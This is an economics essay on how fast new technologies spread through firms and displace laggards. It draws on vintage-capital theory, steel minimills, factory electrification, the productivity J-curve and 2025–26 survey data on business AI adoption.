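The economist W. E. G. Salter explained in 1960 why old plants can stay open after better ones become available. Suppose an old plant costs 80 a unit to run, while a new one costs 60 a unit to run plus 25 a unit to cover the cost of building it, or 85 in all. The old plant's owner can't recover the money spent building it, so only the 80 matters in deciding whether to keep it open. Nobody will build a new plant without expecting a price of at least 85, and at that price the old plant earns 5 a unit over its running costs. It therefore stays open even though the new plant costs a quarter less to run.

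If the capital cost falls to 15, the new plant's total cost is 75. Investors keep building while the price is above 75, and their extra output pushes the price down. Once the price drops below 80, the old plant loses money on every unit and closes. Førsund and Hjalmarsson (2008), in *Dynamic Analysis of Structural Change and Productivity Measurement*, add that the fall may surprise the investors too if they didn't know how much others were building.

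Higher wages can also close an old plant. Suppose all the running costs are wages, at 10 an hour, so the old plant uses eight hours of work per unit and the new one six. If capital still costs 25 per unit, the old plant becomes more expensive than the new one once the wage passes 12.5. Salter thought this helped explain why American industry was more productive than British industry. *Endogenous Growth Theory in a Vintage Capital Model* (Bardhan and Priale, 1996) quotes him as writing that the best plants in the two countries were comparable, but that Britain had a much longer "tail" of outmoded ones. Lower British wages would have kept those plants profitable.

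Bankruptcy doesn't necessarily end the use of an old technology. Førsund and Hjalmarsson point out that a plant that covers its running costs but not its debts may get a new owner and keep producing. A new technology could therefore bankrupt many owners while closing few of their plants.

Salter's rule, applied to insurance, compares an AI-based newcomer's full cost, including the cost of winning customers and getting licences, with an established insurer's running costs. Insurers own little long-lived machinery and spend heavily on wages, so they probably have less protection under this rule than steelmakers had. But they have already paid for their customers, licences and records, which a newcomer must still acquire.

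### How far apart competing firms are

Crampton doubted that markets remove laggards promptly, because productivity varies so widely within industries. In a survey also called *What Determines Productivity?*, Syverson (2010) reports that within a typical American manufacturing industry, the plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes 1.92 times as much as the plant at the 10th percentile from the same measured inputs. Hsieh and Klenow found average ratios of more than five to one in China and India.

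Syverson reports that more productive firms are more likely to survive in almost every country, period and industry that economists have studied. But this selection is slow enough that wide productivity gaps between firms remain at any given time.

Individual plants move up and down the productivity ranking, however. When economists use a plant's productivity in one year to predict the next year's, they typically get a coefficient of 0.6 to 0.8. If a plant's shortfall shrank at that constant rate, between 8% and 33% of it would remain after five years. Many laggards therefore recover before competition forces them out, much as Mansfield's late adopters of one machine were often early with another. Recovery is probably slower than these figures suggest, because a plant that overstates its hours in one year will seem to recover in the next.

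Some of the productivity gap between plants may not reflect efficiency. Researchers usually measure output by sales, so a plant that can charge more because it has no rival nearby looks more productive. Better software or more skilled workers can also look like efficiency if the data don't record them, and two products in the same official category may differ in quality. But high prices can't be the main explanation, because the gaps tend to be wider when researchers measure physical output. Efficient producers generally charge less, so sales figures understate their advantage.

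Salter's rule also predicts lasting productivity gaps between old and new plants in markets that work well. The gaps are therefore good evidence that markets don't remove unproductive firms within a few years, but weaker evidence that competition is failing. They also show little about any one technology, because other factors usually cause most of the difference between two firms.

### Minimills

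Traditional integrated steelworks make steel from iron ore and coke, while minimills melt scrap in electric furnaces and can be much smaller. *Reallocation and Technology* (Collard-Wexler and De Loecker, 2013) followed American steel plants from 1963 to 2002. No plant could switch from one technology to the other, so minimills could spread only by gaining market share.

Minimills made 24% of hot-rolled bars in 1977, 40% in 1982, 68% in 1997 and 81% in 2002. Their share probably passed half in the late 1980s, about 25 years after they began to move beyond specialty steels. Sheet steel has to be of higher quality, and minimills couldn't make it until the mid-1980s. In 1997 they had only about 15% of sheet sales.

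The decline of the integrated plants fits Salter's rule well. They used more energy than minimills, and by 1982, after energy prices rose in the 1970s, they were paying almost 20% more for their inputs. Over the next two years, prices fell 10% more for bars and ingots, where minimills were gaining, than for sheet. Integrated plants closed where their products competed directly with those of minimills. Plants that opened between 1982 and 1992, mostly minimills, took 20% of the market even though the industry was shrinking.

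The old technology survived in its most productive plants. The average productivity of integrated plants rose as the weaker ones closed, and by 2002 it matched that of minimills. Over the whole period, minimills had been about 7.5% more productive on average, a modest lead in an industry where productivity typically varied by about 30% from plant to plant. That lead lasted for decades and was enough to transform the industry, but only slowly.

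Steel firms could switch technologies more easily than individual plants could, because a firm could build or buy a minimill while it ran down its old works. About 9% of firms owned both kinds of plant, and those firms produced 43% of the industry's output. Part of the apparent displacement was therefore existing steel firms adopting the new technology.

### Shops and factories

Displacement accounted for an even larger share of productivity growth in American retailing. Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan (2006), in *Market Selection, Reallocation, and Restructuring in the U.S. Retail Trade Sector*, found that nearly all the growth in output per worker in the 1990s came from productive new shops replacing much less productive ones that closed. National chains played a large part by opening efficient shops while independent shopkeepers went out of business.

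This happened within about a decade. However, the study measures productivity rather than the spread of a particular technology, so it doesn't show how long any one innovation took to reach most of the market. It also counts shops rather than companies, so when a chain replaces an old branch with a better one, that counts as displacement even though the same company owns both.

Factories are harder to replace than shops. Baily, Hulten and Campbell (1992) found that entry and exit contributed very little to productivity growth in American manufacturing industries over five-year periods. The shift of output from unproductive plants to productive ones contributed much more. So within the five-year limit for rapid spread, a manufacturer that fails to adopt is more likely to lose some of its sales than to disappear.

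### The debit-card shakeout

In the 1970s and early 1980s, American banks formed networks that let their customers use one another's cash machines. In the mid-1980s, networks began to offer debit payments, so that customers could use the same card in shops. Hayashi and Wang (2008) report in *Product Innovation and Network Survival* that the number of networks, which had peaked at around 120, fell by half by the mid-1990s and to fewer than 30 by 2006.

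The share of networks that offered debit rose from 34% in 1987 to 54% in 1995. Because the total number of networks roughly halved, the number offering debit probably fell from about 40 to a little over 30, even though a survey of adoption would have shown steady progress.

Small networks that lacked debit in 1987 were more than three times as likely to fail in a given year as networks that had it. But debit alone may not explain the difference. Large networks were much more likely to adopt it, and large networks without it were still less than half as likely to fail as small ones, so size also gave some protection. The law was changing too. In 1985 the Supreme Court ruled that cash machines were not bank branches, which made it easier to run a network across state lines, and in 1994 Congress let banks open branches in other states.

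In Hayashi and Wang's sample, 40 networks ended in a merger or takeover rather than failure, and the buyers may well have wanted their customers and machines. A takeover can spread a technology faster than failure does, since the new owner can move the customers to its own system, but it also leaves a laggard's owners better off than the claim implies.

### Slower catch-up

Displacement may have slowed in the decades before generative AI. In 2016 the OECD economists Dan Andrews, Chiara Criscuolo and Peter Gal compared the most productive 5% of firms in each industry with the rest, across many rich countries. Between 2001 and 2013, output per worker grew by nearly 3% a year at the leading manufacturers and by well under 1% at the others. The gap was larger in services.

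If competition had been forcing laggards to copy the leaders or shut down, the productivity gap between the top 5% of firms and the rest should have narrowed or at least stayed the same. But the top 5% changes from year to year, so the result doesn't show that a fixed group of firms pulled away. Some leaders may also have gained the power to charge more, which would make them look more productive than they were.

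Research on the United States points the same way. Ryan Decker and colleagues reported in 2020 that hiring had become less responsive to productivity since the 1980s, so productive firms still grew faster than unproductive ones, but by a smaller margin. New firms had also become a smaller share of all firms. In 2019 Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates argued that knowledge was spreading more slowly from leading firms to the rest, and that this could explain much of the decline in business dynamism.

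If this research is right, imitation and displacement weakened at the same time, which is what a critic of the claim needs to show. However, the research covers a period when leading firms' advantage often came from software and data they had built themselves. Small firms can now rent much the same AI models as large ones, so the trend may not continue.

### How much start-ups can replace

The computer age gives a rough idea of how fast new firms can take over an economy. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, used census data to divide American employers into those operating before 1978 and those that started later. By 1998, after two decades in which personal computers spread through offices, the newer firms had only 42% of payroll jobs. That share also includes new restaurants and building companies, most of which owed little to computers.

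New firms added an average of 2.78 million jobs a year between 1982 and 1998, and each year's new firms still had about 80% of their original jobs after five years. At those rates, five years of start-ups would employ about one worker in seven. For new firms to employ half of all workers within five years, they would have to create jobs more than three times as fast as all start-ups combined did in the computer age.

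These job figures may understate how quickly AI-based firms could displace others, because such firms could take a large share of sales with very few employees. But to do so across a whole economy, they would have to win customers, and usually their trust, at a pace that start-ups have rarely managed.

### AI-based entrants

Generative AI seems to have encouraged people to start firms. Esposito and Zhang cite one study in which the number of new firms rose by more than 10% in the industries where AI can help most with founding a company, and another in which it rose by about 20% in industries whose tasks are more exposed to AI. *AI as "Co-founder"* (2025), which covers all firms registered in China between 2021 and 2024, found that generative AI mainly encouraged the entry of small firms.

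More start-ups do not necessarily mean more displacement. Even if the extra firms were as large as usual, a 20% increase would raise the figure of one worker in seven to only about one in six, and the American study found that the new entrants were smaller. *Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top* (2026) found a sharp rise in launches by people working alone, some of them small or short-lived projects. Teams still produced a large share of the highest-ranked launches, and that share grew after generative AI arrived. One person with a good AI model can apparently start a business that once needed several people, but this doesn't yet make the business a threat to a large company.

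Established employers show no clear sign of displacement so far. Esposito and Zhang followed workplaces in 72 American industries from late 2022 to early 2026. Workplaces that were already open had a net loss of jobs equal to 13.6% of 2019 employment. This is normal turnover, since the pace was no faster than in the previous three years and new workplaces more than made up for the losses. The net loss was 14.7% in industries more exposed to AI and 12.5% in less exposed ones, a difference well within the margin of error. New workplaces in the more exposed industries didn't add unusually many jobs either.

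These figures can't rule out displacement. They compare industries by how much of their work AI could do, rather than by how much firms use it, and they count a new branch of an old bank the same way as a new bank. They would also miss a start-up that took a competitor's customers before the competitor cut any jobs. The evidence is still thin, because none of these studies measures the share of sales that AI-based entrants have won in any industry, or counts the established firms that closed because of them.

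### When the adopters are already large

Existing firms, as well as new ones, can displace laggards. *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?* (Firooz, Leduc and Liu, 2026), a San Francisco Fed working paper, models an economy in which each firm can pay a fixed cost to use AI. The most productive firms, which are also the largest, find this worthwhile first. As AI gets cheaper, they use more of it and take sales from other firms. Later, smaller firms adopt AI and win some of those sales back. In the model, the share of sales held by the top 10% of firms rises until about 15% of firms use AI, and then falls.

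Firooz and colleagues put current American adoption at about 18% and conclude that further adoption should reduce concentration. It is less certain that the economy has passed the turning point, because adoption in their model of today's economy is only 15.2%, almost exactly where concentration peaks.

Their data on listed companies fit the general pattern between 2010 and 2018, when industries whose job advertisements shifted more towards AI skills also became more concentrated. For each standard deviation of extra growth in AI hiring, the largest firm's share of sales rose by about 8 percentage points. Between 2019 and 2025 the link almost vanished. This may mean that smaller firms had begun to catch up, but few start-ups are listed, and much else changed between the two periods.

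In both periods, however, profit margins widened more in industries that hired more for AI. If rivals were quickly copying or undercutting the adopters, margins should have narrowed.

The model can't show how quickly non-adopters disappear, because it has a fixed number of firms. A firm that doesn't adopt loses sales but never closes, and the smaller adopters that challenge the leaders are existing firms rather than start-ups. The model also compares economies with more or less AI instead of following one economy over time, so it gives no timescale for the shift from large adopters to small ones.

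## Why does adoption take years even when it pays?

A profitable technology can take years to adopt because firms often have to reorganise their work before it pays off, and at first nobody knows the best way to do that. American manufacturers began using electric motors in the 1880s, but their productivity didn't surge until the 1920s. In 1990 the economic historian Paul David compared this delay with the slow productivity gains from computers, and electrification has been the standard example ever since.

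Before a technology pays off, firms must also spend on other things, including reorganisation, training, software, data and buildings. Economists call this *complementary investment*. Anyone who expects competition to spread AI within a few years has to assume that competition speeds up this spending too.

### From one motor to a new kind of factory

In a steam-powered factory, the engine turned shafts that ran the length of each ceiling and drove the machines by belt, so the machines had to stand in parallel rows. All the shafts turned all day even if only a few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop the whole factory.

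The first manufacturers to adopt electricity usually replaced only the engine. Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* describes a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, where in 1895 two motors in the basement drove 1,700 looms through the existing shafts.

From the early 1890s some factories used *group drive*, in which each group of machines had its own motor and a shorter shaft. At General Electric's works in Schenectady, 43 motors turned about a mile of shafting. Managers could now stop one department without stopping the others, and they could put departments in separate wings.

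A few manufacturers had moved to *unit drive*, with a motor on every machine, before 1900. This removed the overhead shafts, so they could arrange machines in the order the work was done and install cranes and skylights. But unit drive became the most common system only after the First World War. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) reports that firms in the 1920s built new factories around unit drive, often on a single storey, so that materials moved through the plant faster and more reliably.

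The table shows the spread of motors alongside John Kendrick's estimates of productivity in American manufacturing, which Devine reprints. Both productivity columns start at 100 in 1899.

| Year | Electric share of power for machinery | Output per hour worked | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 100 | 100 |
| 1909 | 25% | 114 | 85 |
| 1919 | 53% | 128 | 70 |
| 1929 | 78% | 220 | 107 |

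Despite the spread of motors, manufacturers in 1919 were getting 30% less output from each unit of capital than twenty years earlier. Output per hour then rose by 72% over the next decade, after rising by only 12% over the previous one.

### Why the larger gains took so long

Early adopters had only a small cost advantage over their rivals. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%, but fuel made up only 0.5 to 3% of production costs, so it saved less than 1% of those costs, which competitors would hardly have noticed.

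Reorganising the factory brought much larger gains. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, reported that factories with electric drive often produced 20 or 30% more with the same floor space, machines and workers. His figures came from enthusiasts at engineering meetings, so they probably describe the better cases. Still, some manufacturers evidently knew about these gains two decades before they appeared in the national figures.

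Engineers disagreed about whether unit drive was worth the cost. It often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, because each motor had to be large enough for its own machine's heaviest load. In 1926, an engineer at General Electric still recommended group drive for many uses.

The machines also had to change. Toolmakers had designed them for belts, and by 1904 several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted only 30% of their models for individual motors. Cheap grid power came even later. In 1909 factories generated the electricity for 64% of their motor capacity themselves, and by 1919 they bought the power for most of it. Many owners also kept old plants running because the equipment still covered its costs.

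David and Wright measure the delay with *total factor productivity*, which is output relative to labour and capital combined. In American manufacturing it grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, so they probably shared a cause.

Electricity was one shared cause, but labour had also become expensive. War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. This gave employers a strong new reason to save labour just as they were rebuilding their factories. David and Wright think the two changes reinforced each other, which makes it hard to say how much of the surge electricity alone would have produced.

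Damron's *Gains from factory electrification* found that, among North Carolina manufacturers between 1905 and 1926, those that electrified increased their productivity and output relative to those that did not. Such an advantage could put pressure on rivals, but electrification may not explain all of it, because ambitious owners may have been both quicker to electrify and better at running a factory.

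### The productivity J-curve

Sound complementary investment can make a firm look less productive at first. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) explains this as a measurement problem. A firm uses its staff to build things that its accounts don't record, such as new procedures and trained workers. Its measured output falls while it builds them and rises once it uses them, roughly tracing a J.

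Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each make $100,000 worth of goods a year. For two years, ten of them stop making goods to work out how to use a new technology and train the others.

| | Before | Years 1 and 2 | Year 3 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goods made per year | $10.0m | $9.0m | $10.4m |
| Unrecorded assets built per year | 0 | $1.0m | 0 |
| Measured output per worker | $100,000 | $90,000 | $104,000 |
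| Output per worker with those assets included | $100,000 | $100,000 | $104,000 |

Official statistics would show productivity falling by 10% and later jumping by 16%. The workers were as productive as before in the first two years, but part of what they produced went uncounted. The later rise is the return on $2 million of assets that don't appear in the accounts, so the firm appears to produce more without using more inputs.

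The same error can affect a whole economy. For one type of equipment, the gap between true productivity growth $g^*$ and measured growth $g$ is

$$g^* - g = \left(\frac{\lambda}{z} - 1\right)\frac{zI}{Y}\,(g_I - g_K)$$

Here $\lambda/z$ is the value of a dollar of equipment once the other assets it needs are in place, and $zI/Y$ is spending on the equipment as a share of output. Investment in the equipment grows at rate $g_I$ and the capital stock at rate $g_K$. If each dollar of equipment needs two dollars of unrecorded assets, $\lambda/z$ is 3. If firms spend 2% of output on the equipment, and that spending grows by 20% a year while the capital stock grows by 5%, measured growth is too low by 0.6 percentage points a year. Once investment growth slows to below that of the capital stock, measured growth becomes too high.

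Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that correcting for this error in hardware and software raises American total factor productivity 11.3% above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. They found that the effects from AI were still small at that point but growing.

If they are right, a new technology may be doing more good than the statistics suggest. But the firm in the example would still have a cash problem. It gives up $2 million of output over two years and gains $0.4 million a year afterwards, so it doesn't break even until the end of year 7, ignoring interest. For the first two years, it has less to sell than a competitor that didn't adopt the technology.

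### What firms spend around their computers

Businesses' investments in software, training and new ways of working to complement computers may have cost several times as much as the hardware. Brynjolfsson and Yang's *The Intangible Benefits and Costs of Investments* found, using eight years of data on more than 1,000 American firms, that each extra dollar of computers went with up to ten dollars of extra stock-market value. Investors wouldn't pay ten dollars for a dollar's worth of computers, so the other nine presumably reflected assets such as those complementary investments.

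A later estimate by the same two economists and Lorin Hitt was as high as $11.80, with a margin of error from about $4 to $20. These ratios may be too high, because well-run firms may buy more computers and also be worth more for other reasons. But if nine-tenths of the cost is complementary investment, halving the price of computers cuts the total cost of the project by only 5%.

In *Information Technology, Workplace Organization, and the Demand for Skilled Labor*, Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2002) used data on individual firms and found that computers, workplace reorganisation and new products were complements, so each was worth more to a firm that had the others. Brynjolfsson and Hitt had reported in 1998 that firms with both computers and decentralised work were about 5% more productive than firms with neither, and that buying computers without reorganising could leave a firm worse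 off. A manager who responds to a rival by buying the same software without reorganising may therefore harm the firm.

Tambe, Hitt and colleagues (2019), in *IT, AI and the Growth of Intangible Capital*, estimate that unrecorded assets related to information technology made up about a quarter of firms' total assets by 2016, and that a small group of "superstar" firms owned a disproportionate share of them. A lagging firm can buy the same computers as a superstar firm in a week, but it would have to build most of the unrecorded assets itself.

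### Cotton mills with nothing to convert

Old factories and old habits don't fully explain slow adoption, because it also happened in an industry that started from scratch. Réka Juhász, Mara Squicciarini and Nico Voigtländer studied French cotton spinning, which people did at home before mechanisation. The first mill owners had no old factories to convert, but they had to work out how to run a factory, including how to lay out the building, carry power to the machines and supervise workers who were used to setting their own hours.

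The researchers used French archives to compare spinning mills in 1806 with those operating around 1840. They made the same comparison for metalworking and papermaking, which already took place in workshops or mills and needed much less reorganisation to use new technology.

In 1806 productivity varied enormously between cotton mills, and many did very badly even though they used the new machines. By about 1840 the worst performers had largely gone, and their exit accounted for much of the industry's productivity growth. In the other two industries, productivity rose more evenly across good and bad plants. The researchers conclude that early mill owners were learning by trial and error, and that later entrants could start with better methods.

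Competition probably played a part here, since badly organised mills closed and better ones replaced them. But this took about a generation, and many of the mills that closed had adopted the new technology. A mill owner who mechanised early to stay ahead of competitors could easily have gone out of business.

### Telephone operators at AT&T

AT&T, which ran most of America's telephone network, took even longer to replace its operators with automatic switches. Automatic switching existed by around 1890, and some independent telephone companies soon used it, but AT&T started only in the late 1910s. It had converted more than half of the country's network by 1940, and it closed its last manual exchange in 1978.

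James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross used AT&T's records to find out why. Operators had once made up more than half of the company's workforce, and nearly every other part of the business depended on how they worked. Besides connecting calls, they helped customers find numbers and recorded what to charge. To automate, AT&T had to give customers telephones with dials and teach them to use them, change its numbering and billing, and adapt the switches to a network it had built around operators.

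Some of the delay made business sense, because automatic switching paid first in large cities, where connecting calls by hand was most complicated. A thousand customers can make about half a million different connections, while ten thousand can make about 50 million. Smaller places became worth converting as equipment got cheaper and local networks grew.

AT&T had plenty of money and its own research laboratories, so the case shows how slowly even a capable company can change a system whose parts depend on one another. But it is a weak test of competitive pressure because AT&T had little competition for most of those sixty years. A rival that could take its customers might have made it move faster.

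### When workers lose from a better method

Even a cheap and simple improvement can fail if the people who have to use it would lose money. David Atkin and colleagues showed this in an experiment, published in 2017, with soccer-ball makers in Sialkot, Pakistan. They invented a cutting tool that got more pieces out of each sheet of artificial leather. It saved about 1% of total costs, a worthwhile amount in a business with thin margins, and nearly every firm stood to gain.

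Thirty-five randomly chosen firms received the tool, but after 15 months only five were using it in production. The firms typically paid cutters per piece, so cutters gained nothing from saving material and earned less while the unfamiliar tool slowed them down. Some cutters told the owners that the tool didn't work well.

Atkin and colleagues then ran a second experiment among the firms that had the tool. At each firm in a randomly chosen group, they offered one cutter and one printer a bonus of about a month's pay for showing the owner that they could use the tool. Adoption rose significantly. Any owner could have paid the bonus, which was tiny compared with what a firm could save, but most had not changed how they paid their workers.

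This is a small experiment in one industry. But the firms sold similar goods in the same export market, and after more than a year, competition hadn't led most of them to fix a problem that was cheap to fix. Owners who depend on employees to tell them whether a technology works may not know they have a problem.

### Early losses from AI in American factories

*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest thing to a J-curve for AI. The researchers worked with the US Census Bureau on surveys covering 2017 and 2021, before generative AI spread. The technologies studied included machine vision, AI that predicts when equipment needs maintenance, and AI-controlled robots.

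In 2021, plants that scored one standard deviation higher on an index of AI use had total factor productivity 1.33% lower than otherwise similar plants. A separate analysis found a loss of about 2%. It followed firms from 2012 to 2017, so lasting differences between firms couldn't explain the result.

A third method gives a loss of 44%. It compares plants whose managers named a lack of AI expertise as a barrier with plants whose managers didn't, on the assumption that this barrier affected productivity only through the use of AI. The estimate applies to plants that adopted AI only because they had the expertise, roughly 3% of the sample, and McElheran and colleagues don't consider it typical. It is also a large extrapolation, because plants without the barrier used only about 8% more AI. The two smaller estimates are a better guide to the average plant.

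Some of the damage was real, unlike the purely statistical dip in the example. Plants that used more AI accumulated unfinished goods, bought more robots and cut jobs. Plants at least 25 years old suffered most. Many of them gave up useful routines, such as reviewing performance figures with shop-floor workers, which may explain about half their loss. But that estimate uses the same uncertain method as the 44% figure.

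Firms that used AI in 2017 and survived until 2021 grew faster than other survivors in sales, employment and output per worker. Among younger plants, a one-standard-deviation increase in AI use was associated with about 2% more growth in labour productivity over the four years. This pattern fits the rising part of a J-curve, but the comparison leaves out firms that closed, so it overstates what a new adopter could expect. We can't tell from the data when the average adopter's gains overtook its losses.

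Losses at one plant may also overstate the loss to the whole company. McElheran and colleagues found signs that plants without AI became more productive when other plants in the same company used it. A large company may therefore recover part of one plant's losses at its other plants, which a competitor with only one plant can't do.

### Can competition speed up the reorganisation?

Firms may reorganise faster under enough pressure. In the 1980s, Minnesota's iron-ore mines relaxed their work rules within a few years of facing closure. But their managers already knew which rules wasted time, so they needed agreement to change them more than they needed to find out what to change.

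Moving faster usually costs more. Brynjolfsson and colleagues assume that the cost of investment rises faster than its pace, which is one reason firms can't instantly copy what a competitor has built. Suppose that finishing the reorganisation in the earlier example in one year instead of two doubles its total cost from $2 million to $4 million. The firm would pay $2 million more to get one extra year of a $0.4 million gain. That would be worthwhile only if finishing a year sooner also saved it more than $1.6 million that competitors would otherwise take, equal to 16% of its yearly sales before the change. Competition can make hurrying worthwhile, but only if it is severe and the firm can keep or win back the business by catching up.

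Money can speed up much of the work. A firm can train people at several sites at once, hire engineers who have done the job elsewhere, and compensate workers who would lose pay. Suppliers may also help, because they want to sell. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company offered to lend manufacturers electric motors and to do the engineering and installation for free. In McElheran and colleagues' survey, 43% of plant managers said cost had prevented or delayed their use of AI. Falling prices or generous suppliers could reduce that obstacle.

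Another 28% said they had trouble identifying a use for AI in their business. A larger budget helps less with that, because businesses have to experiment and wait for the results. An insurer that lets AI settle claims, for example, may have to wait a year or more to learn how many it got wrong.

More competitors can help by trying more things at once. Suppose that one attempt in ten at a new way of working succeeds, and each attempt takes a year. A firm on its own needs ten years on average. If ten firms try different things and can all copy the first success, they need about a year and a half. Adding more firms shortens the wait further, but never to less than the year that one attempt takes. (Whether AI could do some of this work itself is a separate question.)

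That calculation assumes that the successful firm's methods become known. Henry Ford was unusually open about his assembly lines, and David and Wright report that the system spread rapidly through American industry in the 1920s. A firm facing fierce competition has more reason to keep its methods secret. If it expects rivals to copy them anyway, it has less reason to pay for the experiments.

### What newcomers still have to learn

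Crampton's case for displacement relied on new firms having no old habits to unlearn. New firms do save the cost of converting old plants and retraining staff, and in McElheran and colleagues' data, young firms had smaller early losses from AI than old ones. But a new firm can use only methods that somebody has already worked out. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company opened a new factory in Connecticut with workshops in six wings, a layout that would have been very awkward with steam-driven shafts. Though modern for its time, the factory still used group drive. The company had no old building to constrain it, but standard machine tools for unit drive and cheap power from the grid were years away.

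Firms can gain more from a new technology by adopting it after others have made the early mistakes. British industry electrified later than American industry and built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, yet by the end of the 1930s British factories used electric power about as widely as American ones. David and Wright attribute this partly to the advantage of adopting a system that Americans had already developed. Productivity growth, however, remained slower in Britain. Total factor productivity in British manufacturing grew by 1.9% a year between 1924 and 1937, up from 0.6% before the First World War but far below the American rate in the 1920s. David and Wright suggest that schooling and training explain part of the difference, since American employers could hire from a growing supply of high-school graduates while Britain's old apprenticeships were declining without an adequate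 replacement.

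## How fast is AI spreading among firms, and is competition the reason?

In autumn 2026, a little under a quarter of American firms reported using AI in the previous two weeks. Other measures range from about a third to nearly nine in ten. Most adopters use AI lightly, and few report higher sales. Many managers say they adopted AI to stay competitive, but there is little direct evidence that rivals' adoption led them to adopt it.

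### What the main surveys count

The US Census Bureau surveys about 200,000 businesses every two weeks. In September 2023 it began asking whether they had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". Tabarrok (2026) reports in *AI and Employment* that 3.7% said yes at first and about 10% did by late 2025.

In November 2025 the Bureau began asking instead about AI use in any business function, and reported use jumped to about 18%. A bakery that used a chatbot only to write advertisements could fairly have answered no to the old question but should answer yes to the new one. A chart that joins the two series therefore shows a surge that comes mainly from the new wording.

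*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) cites a Census figure that 19.8% of firms used AI in late April 2026. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) averages the six surveys up to early October, using the Bureau's files. On that average, 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, up from around 30% in February. The share was between 21% and 24% in each size group below 50 employees. Since most firms are small, the overall share was probably about 23%.

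If the ratio of users to non-users keeps growing at its recent pace, half of large American firms will report using AI in 2027, and half of all firms will around 2029. The later date would be about seven years after ChatGPT's release, which is moderate rather than rapid. These figures count any use of AI, which is a much weaker test than using it for half of output. The next figures may be hard to compare with these because an executive order changed the survey's wording. Since 19 October 2026, it has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI.

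Payment records give a much higher figure. Ramp, which provides payment cards and bill-paying services to businesses, counts a customer as an adopter if it paid for any AI product that month. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) puts Ramp's figure for September 2026 at 55.9%. This covers only Ramp's customers, who may well be keener on new technology than most businesses, although the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) describes it as more than half of all businesses. The data also miss free tools and AI features built into other software, so they undercount use among Ramp's customers.

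The British government published its second *AI adoption survey* in October 2026, based on interviews between January and April. *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* (Ingham, 2026) reports that 32% of businesses were using AI, twice the share a year earlier, as were 52% of larger businesses. In a separate survey by the Office for National Statistics (ONS), the share of firms with at least ten employees that use AI rose from about 12% in September 2023 to about 35% in June 2026.

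The highest figures come from surveys of managers. Yotzov and colleagues found that 69% of firms in four countries used AI in the winter of 2025–26. The ONS puts their figure for American firms at about 78%, more than four times the Census Bureau's figure for that winter. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one business function.

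| Measure | What counts as adoption | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Census, old question | Used AI to produce goods or services in the last two weeks | Late 2025 | About 10% |
| US Census, new question | Used AI in any business function in the last two weeks | Autumn 2026 | About 23% |
| British government survey | Uses at least one AI technology | Early 2026 | 32% |
| ONS | Uses at least one AI technology (10 or more employees) | June 2026 | About 35% |
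| Ramp | Paid for an AI product that month (Ramp customers) | September 2026 | 55.9% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | An executive says the firm uses AI | Winter 2025–26 | 69% |
| McKinsey | A respondent says their organisation regularly uses AI in at least one function | Mid-2026 | Nearly 90% |

Part of the gap comes from the firms each survey covers. More than a third of McKinsey's respondents worked at organisations with over $1 billion in revenue, while most of the firms in the Census figures are small. The survey questions also differ. An executive can count a company as a user because one department has a chatbot, even if nobody opened it in the last two weeks.

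The Census figure best describes the typical American firm, but it may understate how much of the economy uses AI, because large firms use AI more and produce far more than small ones. None of these surveys measures the share of output that firms produce with AI.

### How much adopters use it

Most firms that adopt AI use it for a small part of their work. ONS found that only 10% of British adopters with at least ten employees used it extensively, which is about 3.5% of all British firms of that size. In 15% of adopting firms, more than half the staff used AI in their daily work. The average adopter used 1.6 kinds of AI technology, up from 1.4 in 2023. Larger firms were often unsure how much they used AI, so these figures are less certain for them.

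American firms that use AI have mostly added it to existing work without reorganising that work. Tabarrok cites a Census supplement from the winter of 2025–26 in which 64% of adopters said they had changed nothing about their business to use AI, while 15% had trained staff and 15% had built new workflows. Among firms using generative AI, 85% named writing or editing as one of its biggest uses, and 13% named coding.

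About a tenth of adopters said AI had taken over a task that an employee used to do. Of those, 7.1% said it had taken over a large number of tasks, up from 2.4% two years earlier. That growth is fast, but only about one in 700 American firms say AI has taken over a large number of tasks.

Yu and colleagues used a language model to score how deeply each company in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, had adopted AI, based on the annual reports the companies file with regulators. Scores ran from 1, for no sign of current use, to 5, for AI at the core of the company's strategy and financial performance. In 2025, 11% of companies scored 5 and another 10% scored 4, which means they used AI in production with definite financial goals. In 2022, only 5% scored 4 or 5.

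Technology companies account for about two-thirds of those with the top score. Outside that sector, most companies were still at an earlier stage:

| Industry | No sign of use | AI in some products or processes | In production | Deeply integrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software and services | 0% | 23% | 7% | 70% |
| Retailing | 24% | 53% | 6% | 6% |
| Banks | 8% | 85% | 8% | 0% |
| Insurance | 4% | 61% | 9% | 0% |
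| Utilities | 48% | 35% | 3% | 0% |
| Energy | 55% | 23% | 5% | 5% |

(The remaining companies were exploring AI or preparing to use it.)

Companies face penalties for misleading investors, so these reports are probably more reliable than press releases. But the scores reflect how important AI is to a company's business, including the products it sells. A software company that sells AI can score 5 even if its own accountants and lawyers hardly use it. The scores may therefore overstate how much technology companies have changed their own work.

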